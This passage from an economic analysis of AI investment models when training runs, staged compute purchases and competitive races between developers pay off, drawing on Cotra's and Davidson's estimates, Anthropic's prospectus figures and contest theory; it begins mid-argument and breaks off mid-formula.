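A payer who is sure that the compute requirement lies within the next ten steps, and thinks each step equally likely, gives the first run a 1/10 chance of success. If it fails, the second run has a 1/9 chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 1/8 chance. With the $10 trillion prize, the third run has an expected payoff of $1.25 trillion, which justifies its $1 trillion cost. The fourth has an expected payoff of only $1.43 trillion and costs $10 trillion. If the first nine runs fail, the tenth is certain to succeed, but it would cost $10 quintillion.

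A payer who suspects that no amount of computation will suffice learns something different from each failure. The table compares four starting beliefs.

| Belief before the first run | Chance for run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Worth of run 3 (cost $1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the next ten steps will suffice | 10% | 11.1% | 12.5% | 14.3% | $1.25 trillion |
| The same, with a 10% chance that none ever will | 9% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 12.3% | $1.1 trillion |
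| The same, with a 50% chance that none ever will | 5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% | $560 billion |
| Every step has the same unknown chance | 10% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.7% | $830 billion |

In the third row, the chance that the next run succeeds rises slightly with each failure, but the probability that computation will never suffice rises faster, from 50 percent to 59 percent after three failures and 91 percent after nine. The payer should stop before the $1 trillion run.

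The last row applies Davidson's updating rule to tenfold steps. The chance of success per step is unknown, so each failure is evidence that it is low. With his preferred settings, the estimate falls from 1/10 to 1/11 and then 1/12. The first and last rows both start at 10 percent but lead to opposite conclusions about the third run, because only the first assumes an upper limit on the compute required. Accepting Cotra's highest estimate, which is based on evolution, implies such a limit. Davidson assigns 10 to 20 percent to the possibility that developers can never build the technology, and Cotra assigns 10 percent to the possibility that all of her estimates are far too low.

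People who doubt that more computation will be enough usually point to a lack of data. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, one reader argued that language models had been lucky because people had already written an enormous amount of text to train them on, and that no such supply may exist for harder abilities. Another replied that money can buy data. For a tenth of the cost of a $10 billion run, a company could pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce it. The first reader answered that this works for known kinds of data, but nobody knows what data would teach general intelligence. If that is right, the next tenfold increase in computation adds very little, and the money should go toward finding the right data instead.

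### Waiting for better algorithms and cheaper chips

A developer can also gain a tenfold increase in effective compute by waiting for better algorithms and cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year, so a tenfold drop takes about 20 months. Cotra's trends implied about four years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute.

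Suppose the prize and the chance of success don't change while the payer waits. If *W* is the expected payoff, *C* is the cost of the run and *r* is the discount rate, waiting a year gives up about *r* × (*W* − *C*) by delaying the net gain. It saves about *g* × *C*, where *g* is the rate at which the cost falls. The payer should buy when the two are equal, which happens when

*C* / *W* = *r* / (*r* + *g*)

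If the discount rate is 8 percent and costs fall fourfold each year, the right-hand side of the formula is about 5 percent. (The formula uses continuously compounded rates, here 0.077 and 1.40.) A run with an expected payoff of $1 trillion breaks even at a cost of $1 trillion, but a patient payer should wait until it costs about $50 billion. On Cotra's slower trends, the payer should buy at about $120 billion.

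This test is much stricter than the payoff calculation, but few firms can wait as long as it requires. If a rival has an even chance each year of taking the whole prize, the payer should buy once the cost falls to about 35 percent of the expected payoff. Waiting also depends on somebody else making the improvements. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or answering users. If every developer waited, nobody would run the experiments that improve algorithms, and the cost would fall more slowly.

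As of mid-2025, Epoch AI put the largest training run to date, for xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. After five years of threefold yearly improvement, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, roughly ten times Cotra's lowest estimate. She gave that estimate only a 5 percent probability, so the run's failure to produce transformative AI should change her distribution very little. Her next estimate, 10³², is three tenfold steps higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3, at around $500 million. A run three tenfold steps larger would cost $500 billion, or 1.6 percent of US GDP. A developer could instead wait a little over three years from 2025 and pay about $5 billion.

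The government project that Epoch AI studied would include a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. The same adjustment, for seven years of better algorithms, would raise that run from one five-hundredth of Cotra's 10³² estimate to the equivalent of about four times the estimate. But researchers measure algorithmic progress by how little compute a model needs to match earlier results, and those reductions may not carry over to abilities that no model has yet.

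Money also can't buy several tenfold increases in training compute at once. Epoch AI cautions that a thousandfold jump needs scaling experiments and trial runs, which take time, and suggests that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

### Why a developer shouldn't just train for longer

A developer could try to climb a step with the same chips by running them ten times as long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why this usually fails. Their developer has a fixed budget and a deadline *T*, and chooses when to buy chips and start training. Starting at time *S* gives a total computation of

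*H*₀ × e^(*g* × *S*) × (*T* − *S*)

Here *H*₀ is the computing speed the budget would buy today, and *g* is the rate at which that speed improves. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to train. Total training compute is largest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. If only chips improve, at an estimated 28 percent a year, the best run lasts 3.6 years. Including estimated algorithmic progress shortens it to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget is also growing, the best run lasts 6.5 months, or 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run.

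At the rates of progress in chips and algorithms that Epoch AI now estimates, a developer with a fixed budget would get the most effective compute by starting 8.6 months before the deadline. Starting three years before it would yield only about a sixth as much.

Developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On that trend, they will reach the limit on run length around 2027. After that, a tenfold increase in compute will need close to ten times as many chips, and its equipment cost will rise faster than before.

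*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested this theory on 95 past runs and concluded that developers don't behave as it assumes. They trained on chips that were on average two and a half years old. New chips appear every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually brings no better hardware, and developers can keep using their chips after the run ends. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within most of the theory's limits. A researcher at Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement during training against the disadvantage of releasing late, but he still expects a limit of about a year to hold. Under either account, a developer who trained for ten years to save on chips would fall behind nearly all competitors.

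### What extra compute has bought

Measuring the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute would require models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Meta came close to providing these in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute, assuming that methods barely improved over those months. It then tests the estimate on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with ten times the compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

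Earlier results had suggested that scores rise by a similar amount each time model size grows by the same factor. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) put the gain on one group of language tasks at about 4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, though Google's PaLM models improved faster.

A tenfold increase in training compute can deliver the expected gain on benchmarks and still not pay off. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted, but it disappointed OpenAI. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI judged it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, reports that its prices were 15 times those of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, for text the model reads and ten times as high for text it writes.

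Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a change from OpenAI's earlier generations. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it to carry out tasks, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Reasoning methods developed around September 2024 made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. For a run with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training adds $4 million to the cost, while tripling pre-training adds $400 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer match the same run with only $20 million of pre-training.

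Better methods saved OpenAI about one tenfold increase in compute on the final training run, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research computing still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The saving is also temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale post-training tenfold every four months, and two such increases would make it as expensive as pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

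People outside OpenAI can't easily check how much extra training compute improved GPT-6. *GPT 6*, a page that tracks the model, quotes Sam Altman as saying in March 2026 that OpenAI was training what he thought would be the world's best model at its new data center in Abilene, Texas. The page guesses that this was GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's performance to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so its scores can't show how much any one of those investments contributed.

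Extra computation also helps when a trained model is in use. On Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 when it reasons briefly and 57 at its highest setting, with no further training. A buyer can therefore get some of the gain of a larger training run by paying for extra computation only on the tasks that need it. Developers are adding capacity for this use quickly. Epoch AI reported on its *Publications* page in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

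The apparent gain is larger when many models are compared. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* finds that models with ten times the training compute can complete tasks that take people about five times as long. At that rate, moving from one-hour tasks to month-long ones would take a little over three tenfold increases. But training compute explains only 73 percent of the variation in task length, and a model's release date predicts it better. Newer models have more compute, better algorithms and more post-training, so the fivefold gain includes the effects of all three.

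Benchmark scores don't measure the chance that the next tenfold increase in training compute produces transformative AI, which is what the payoff calculation needs. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its index of benchmark scores, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when it tried them on its own work. Scores can keep rising through several more tenfold increases without anyone learning how many more it would take to reach transformative AI.

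Davidson's central estimate of two percentage points per step and the ladder's ten are therefore both still defensible. A firm that keeps 2 to 5 percent of a $100 trillion prize, as recent leads suggest, would break even on a run costing between $40 billion and $500 billion, or 0.1 to 1.6 percent of US GDP. If the firm could safely wait, it should spend much less.

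## Investing in stages as revenue arrives

A firm can pay for a small part of a project, see how that goes, and then decide about the rest. Economists call the right, but not the obligation, to invest later a real option. The standard treatment is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. They study investments that have uncertain payoffs and can be postponed but not undone. They argue that such a project should do more than repay its cost, because investing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

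One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building the factory today gains $600 on average, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains $773 on average, in today's money.

The owner learns next year's widget price for free, but someone has to pay to train larger AI models before anyone learns what they can do. Developers therefore have to get much of their information by building. One way to do this is revenue-gated investment, in which the payer funds each larger round only when the last has earned enough or shown enough promise.

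### A pilot before the trillion-dollar stage

Suppose a project costs $1.1 trillion and has a 10 percent chance of bringing its owner $10 trillion. Paying for all of it at once loses $0.1 trillion on average. Now suppose the owner can split it into a $100 billion pilot and a $1 trillion second stage, and the pilot reveals whether the second stage will work. Nine times in ten, the owner stops after losing $100 billion. One time in ten, the owner spends the other $1 trillion and collects $10 trillion. In trillions of dollars, the expected gain is

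−0.1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.8

The expected outlay is only $0.2 trillion, because the owner usually never pays for the second stage.

Real pilots are less informative. Let *h* be the chance that the pilot goes well if the second stage would work, and *f* the chance that it goes well if the second stage would fail. An owner who continues only after a good pilot gains, in trillions,

0.9 × (*h* − *f*) − 0.1

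The table assumes the pilot is equally reliable in both cases, so a pilot that is right 80 percent of the time has an *h* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.2.

| How often the pilot is right | Chance that the second stage works after a good pilot | Expected outlay | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $200 billion | $800 billion |
| 90% | 50% | $280 billion | $620 billion |
| 80% | 31% | $360 billion | $440 billion |
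| 70% | 21% | $440 billion | $260 billion |
| 60% | 14% | $520 billion | $80 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $600 billion | −$100 billion |

A pilot that is right 56 percent of the time, slightly better than a coin toss, repays its cost. This example favors pilots, though, because the second stage would exactly break even without one, and information is worth most when the decision is close. If a firm keeps 5 percent of $100 trillion, its prize is $5 trillion, and the pilot has to be right about 77 percent of the time to repay its cost. A firm that keeps 2 percent breaks even only with a perfect pilot.

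Revenue shows that customers want today's models, which is weak evidence about whether a run ten times larger would produce transformative AI. But it also offsets the cost of the pilot. If the pilot's models earned $100 billion after the cost of serving customers, the owner would break even, even if it learned nothing from the pilot.

### Why developers don't wait

A pilot takes time, and a rival may win in the meantime. If the perfect pilot takes two years, the expected gain falls from $0.8 trillion to $0.67 trillion at a discount rate of 8 percent. If a rival also has an even chance each year of taking the whole prize, the expected gain falls to about $0.09 trillion. That is still better than losing $0.1 trillion by paying for everything at once.

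If the payer gives the project an even chance of success, however, committing everything at once gains $3.9 trillion, while running the pilot first gains only $0.9 trillion under the same rivalry. People who are confident about AI therefore have a reason to skip stages. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic takes a similar view of its own position, since its core plan is to have its models speed up its AI research and it claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

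Developers also have to order computing capacity long before they need it, because suppliers take years to build data centers, connect them to power and make the chips. Suppose a firm's revenue triples every year, it wants to spend half its revenue on computing, and it has to order 18 months ahead. It expects revenue to be 5.2 times higher when the capacity arrives, so it orders capacity that costs 2.6 times its current revenue. If revenue only doubles in those 18 months, computing costs 1.3 times revenue, which puts the firm in serious financial trouble.

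Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links its recent results to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its computing bill in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, roughly ten times its average quarterly revenue in the first half of 2025, when it would have been ordering part of that capacity. A firm in this position can tie its spending to forecasts of revenue, but not to revenue it has already earned.

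Ordering too little computing is also costly. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* describes how Anthropic ran short in 2025 after its programming tool Claude Code became a hit, and how it then limited free use and raised some prices. Amodei called the range of computing the company might need a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid.

Anthropic then paid extra for computing capacity at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for donations and $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If long-term capacity were a third cheaper,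 ordering it earlier would have saved about $1.7 billion in the quarter, but the company would have given up the option to wait.

Uncertainty can even be a reason to build more. In the model by Wachter and Wachter, firms have to install capital before they know whether the next jump in productivity will come. If *p* is the chance of a 2.69-fold jump in the coming year, the best capital stock is larger than it would be with no such chance by a factor of

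(1 − *p* + *p* × 2.69^(2/3))^(3/2)

With *p* at 50 percent, the factor is about 1.8. If the jump doesn't come, the firm owns nearly twice the equipment it needs. Because chips wear out quickly, at 25 percent a year in the model, the firm could shed the excess in two years by not replacing chips as they wear out, as long as it survives that long.

### What the chips can do if training disappoints

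A firm that builds a data center for training can also use it to serve customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing went to serving customers, and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply.

So it could move chips from research to serving paying customers. It kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served customers, or 66 cents after also paying partner fees and marketing. Prices could fall a long way before a reassigned chip stopped covering its cost. This makes a cluster a much safer purchase than a single training run, whose cost can't be recovered if it fails.

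The fallback is weakest if training disappoints because larger models no longer improve much, which is when the developer needs it most. In that case, rivals catch up, cheap open-weight models become good enough for more customers, and demand for the developer's chips falls along with the value of its research. The fallback also depends on the kind of chip. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports a warning from the ratings agency KBRA that Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Broadcom is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers.

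The buildings and the power supply last longer than the chips. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. When the leases end, the company can decide whether to fill the building with new chips, but even if it doesn't, it may owe money for another 15 years of electricity.

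### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. The first full-year figures came from a confidential draft, which The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) covered. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so its figures are less reliable. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives the latest, from a source who spoke to Reuters.

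| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's computing costs | OpenAI's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.4 billion | about $2.4 billion | $6 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | over $20 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion (unaudited) | $3.4 billion (unaudited) | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion (unaudited) | $5.6 billion (unaudited) | – |
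| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion (unaudited) | – | $50 billion in October (unaudited) |

The Anthropic column shows revenue earned in each period, while the OpenAI column shows annualized revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year. Amodei's figure of $9 billion to $10 billion for Anthropic in 2025 was evidently annualized too, since the company recorded only about half of that as revenue. OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to the same source, but Axios had reported in September that it was already close to that.

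Investors have funded Anthropic in increasingly large rounds. The Singaporean state fund GIC led a $30 billion round in early 2026, when the company's annualized revenue was $14 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised in the company's November stock-market listing and a linked private sale of shares at $107 billion. Most of that money went to the company. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

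According to UA.News, Anthropic can pay Broadcom for leased equipment with up to $42 billion of notes that convert into shares, on terms that depend on Anthropic's revenue. The interest rate is 9 percent if revenue meets the agreed conditions. Otherwise it rises to 13 percent, and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 percent of the shares' market price.

### What Anthropic could cancel

The first widely reported total for Anthropic's commitments was $518 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September 2026, breaks this down among six suppliers: Broadcom, Google, Amazon, xAI, Microsoft and AMD. About 80 percent is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The payments run over about a decade, though some reports described the $518 billion as spending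 for the coming year.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports a larger, newer total of $900.9 billion from the final prospectus, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. This total isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it covers all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, some of which run to 2045. Comparable figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX (whose subsidiary xAI supplies the computing) rose 18 percent, from $337 billion in the September report to $397 billion in November.

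The table shows the terms for five suppliers. The end dates and Broadcom's amount come from the September draft, and the other amounts come from later filings.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | – | Only after a default |
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 | It must pay for any capacity it doesn't use |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
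| Amazon | $110 billion | 2036 | Terms similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |

SpaceX is the only one of these suppliers that Anthropic can leave at short notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the fixed terms end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice then, the contracts would end in late April and late June. Anthropic expects to reach the full rate of $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, so it would pay at most about $22 billion from then until the contracts ended, out of a possible $120.5 billion.

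This deal also grew in stages. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put it at $1.25 billion a month in May. But SpaceX has the same right to leave. If computing became scarcer, SpaceX could find a customer who would pay more, just when Anthropic most needed the capacity. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the company would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expects the opposite.

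Even if the $900.9 billion includes the full SpaceX maximum, Anthropic can cancel only about 13 percent of it at short notice. It has some further flexibility in arrangements that don't fix an amount. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* puts potential payments under these at another $150 billion to $175 billion, outside that total. These arrangements come closest to real options, because Anthropic can use the capacity later but hasn't promised to pay a set sum for it.

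Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future work. The revenue that is supposed to justify each round of spending could therefore disappear much faster than the spending could be cut.

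Anthropic can afford for revenue to fall somewhat short of expectations. Over the next twelve months, it owes about as much as it would earn in a year at the third-quarter rate. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will average $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times that revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines. Together with about $105 billion from the listing and the private sale, that would cover about two and a half years of those five deals if the company had no revenue and no other costs.

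Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second but by only 47 percent from the second to the third, and the reason for the slowdown is unclear. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* says that demand may be approaching saturation, or that fast growth may resume. Thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers liking Anthropic's models less than OpenAI's. A shortage of computing could also have held revenue down, since Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Saturation would be a reason to stop building and a shortage would be a reason to build faster, but Anthropic will already owe money for the next round by the time it knows which it is.

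### What this does to a spending ceiling

Suppose a firm plans four stages that cost $40 billion, $80 billion, $160 billion and $320 billion. The last is about one percent of US GDP. After each stage, there is an even chance that the results justify the next. The firm has a one in eight chance of reaching the last stage, and its expected spending is $160 billion, although the whole plan costs $600 billion. Its board might refuse to commit $600 billion in advance but still approve each stage in turn. Whether anyone would promise today to spend one percent of GDP therefore doesn't reliably predict whether someone will. A better forecast would give a probability for each stage instead of a single ceiling.

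The hyperscalers' combined spending has already passed one percent of US GDP this way, and their managers could revise their plans each year. Later stages depend on far more revenue. Emirates 24/7's *The $30 trillion AI question* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US investment in AI will average 3.2 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. To earn a 10 percent return on that investment, the US AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion of revenue a year by 2032. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn between $118 billion and $138 billion a year at their latest reported rates. If investors release money only as revenue grows, spending will level off well before 2032 unless revenue keeps multiplying.

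Revenue gating is much less likely to pay for a single training run at Cotra's ceiling. If a firm spent half its revenue on computing, and half of that on one run, it would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue a year to pay for a $315 billion run. That is almost 19 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Developers also need most of their computing for experiments and customers. If the run took only a tenth of the computing, the firm would need $6.3 trillion a year, a fifth of US GDP. A firm that earned that much would probably have transformative AI already. To train at the ceiling before then, a developer would need investors willing to pay well ahead of its revenue.

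## Races between firms and how much of the prize they consume

A developer's revenue can't pay for a training run at Cotra's ceiling, but the fear of losing to a rival might persuade its investors to pay for one. Each developer's spending lowers the others' chances, and they may spend more in response. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which every rival pays its costs whether or not it wins. Rent dissipation is the fraction of the prize's value that the rivals spend in total. If three firms spend a total of $6 trillion competing for a $10 trillion prize, they dissipate 60 percent of it.

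### How much equal rivals spend

The most common model, the Tullock contest, takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock and works like a raffle. Every dollar buys a ticket, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. If the prize is *V*, a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *X*, the firm's expected profit is

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *X*) − *x*

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *X* / (*x* + *X*)². The firm should therefore keep spending until *V* × *X* / (*x* + *X*)² equals 1. With *n* equal rivals, *X* is (*n* − 1) × *x*, and the solution is

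*x* = (*n* − 1) × *V* / *n*²

In the running example, a firm that keeps 10 percent of the gains wins $10 trillion. The table shows the spending for different numbers of rivals.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Share of US GDP | Together | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | 7.9% | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 3 | $2.2 trillion | 7.1% | $6.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
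| 5 | $1.6 trillion | 5.1% | $8 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 10 | $0.9 trillion | 2.9% | $9 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

As more rivals join, each firm spends less but total spending rises. These sums cover everything a firm does throughout the race to win. If a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final training run, the ratio Cotra uses, a firm that spends $2.2 trillion would spend between $220 billion and $1.1 trillion on the run, or 0.7 to 3.5 percent of GDP.

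The table's figures are for a race that some firm is certain to win. If there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone succeeds, regardless of spending, the expected prize is $1 trillion and every dollar figure falls tenfold. Three rivals then spend about $220 billion each, and the final run costs at most $110 billion, about a third of Cotra's ceiling. If the winner kept only 2 to 5 percent of the gains, as recent leads suggest, spending would fall by another factor of two to five.

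The Tullock contest also leaves out time. Models of patent races include it, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace them to work by Glenn Loury, by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz around 1980. In Loury's version, each firm pays for a research effort that succeeds at a random moment, and paying more makes success likelier in any given year. If *h* is the firm's yearly rate of success, *H* is the rate for all firms combined and *r* is the discount rate, the firm's expected payoff is

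*V* × *h* / (*r* + *H*) − *x*

A race between firms is a Tullock contest when each firm's rate of success is proportional to its spending and the discount rate is zero. When the discount rate is positive, even a firm without rivals has a reason to spend, because spending more gets it the prize sooner.

Suppose the prize is $10 trillion, the discount rate is 8 percent, and a firm can double its rate of success from 25 to 50 percent a year. Doubling is worth $1 trillion to a firm with no rivals. If its rivals have a combined rate of 50 percent, doubling is worth $1.6 trillion. But the firms as a group gain only $0.2 trillion, from the prize arriving a little sooner, and the other $1.4 trillion comes out of the rivals' expected winnings.

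### When the biggest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, unlike a raffle, small spenders have no chance, because the firm that spends the most always wins, and every firm still pays what it spent. If a firm's spending were predictable, a rival could spend slightly more and take the prize, so firms have to vary their spending unpredictably. With two equal firms and a $10 trillion prize, each spends a random amount between zero and $10 trillion, with every amount equally likely, for an average of $5 trillion. Together they spend the whole prize on average, and sometimes more. Adding equal rivals doesn't change the average total.

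The total falls sharply when the prize is worth more to one firm than to another, perhaps because one already has the customers. Let it be worth *V*₁ to the stronger firm and *V*₂ to the weaker one. The weaker firm never spends more than *V*₂, so the stronger firm doesn't need to either, and it spends *V*₂ / 2 on average. The weaker firm stays out part of the time and spends less. Their expected total is

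(*V*₂ / 2) × (1 + *V*₂ / *V*₁)

If the prize is worth $10 trillion to one firm and $5 trillion to the other, they spend a combined $3.75 trillion on average. The weaker firm stays out half the time and breaks even on average, while the stronger firm makes an average profit of $5 trillion.

| Rivals | Total spending, Tullock contest | Total spending, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Three, prize worth $10 trillion to each | $6.7 trillion | $10 trillion |
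| Two, prize worth $10 trillion to each | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Two, prize worth $10 trillion and $5 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $3.75 trillion |

An AI race lies between the two models. A developer with more computing power has better odds of building the best AI system, but OpenAI's disappointment with GPT-4.5 shows that spending the most doesn't guarantee a win.

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies a race that includes this kind of luck and still consumes the whole prize. Each of *N* firms pays a fixed cost *c* per attempt and gets a result of random quality. A firm can stop at any time and submit a result, without knowing how its rivals are doing, and the best submission wins the prize *W*. Each firm keeps trying until a result meets its standard, which a single attempt does with probability *N* × *c* / *W*.

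Suppose three developers compete for $10 trillion and each attempt is a training run that costs $100 billion. Each developer keeps training until a run meets a standard that only 3 percent of runs reach. That takes 33 runs on average and costs $3.3 trillion, so the three together spend the full $10 trillion and make no profit on average. They make no profit because a result that only just meets the standard is worthless, since both rivals will have stopped at something better. A firm with that result is indifferent between stopping and trying again, so the expected profit from trying again must also be zero.

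If a run cost $10 billion instead, each developer would raise its standard and make ten times as many attempts, so total spending wouldn't fall. A developer without rivals, by contrast, saves money when computing gets cheaper. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI developers as a case that is similar in spirit but doesn't fit exactly, because a better model earns more and several developers can profit.

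### Limited budgets, several winners and long races

No developer could pay for 33 runs at $100 billion each. If each of the three developers could afford five, together they would spend at most $1.5 trillion, or 15 percent of the prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that firms keep some profit whenever the number of attempts is limited.

A limited budget has the same effect in the Tullock contest. Three firms that would each like to spend $2.2 trillion but can each raise only $500 billion spend all of it, and each expects a profit of $2.8 trillion. The race is profitable on average, although two of the three firms lose everything they put in. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* gives another reason for firms to spend up to their limits, which is that the return on a chatbot may rise exponentially with its skill. The paper likens the resulting losses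 to a student loan crisis. In all these cases, spending depends on how much money the firms can raise and hardly at all on the size of the prize.

Sharing the market also lowers spending, because firms compete only for the difference between the winner's and the loser's payoffs. If two firms compete in a Tullock contest where the winner gets $7 trillion and the loser $3 trillion, that difference is $4 trillion and they spend $2 trillion in total, compared with $5 trillion when the winner takes the full $10 trillion.

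Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that total spending in the search contest equals the sum of all the prizes minus *N* times the smallest one, where *N* is the number of firms. For a given total prize, spending therefore depends only on how much the last-place firm gets. If three developers would earn $5 trillion, $3 trillion and $2 trillion, they spend $4 trillion. If the top two would earn $5 trillion each and the third nothing, they spend the full $10 trillion, just as they would if a single winner took it all. So a market with room for two large developers can still produce a very expensive race if three or more compete.

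Races that last for several rounds tend to consume less than the whole prize because the trailing firm gives up hope. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study two firms that fight a series of battles, where spending more in a battle gradually raises the chance of winning it. They prove that the firms can't dissipate the whole prize in any contest that a finite number of battles can decide. Total spending is always less than

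(1 − *φ*^*L*) × *V*

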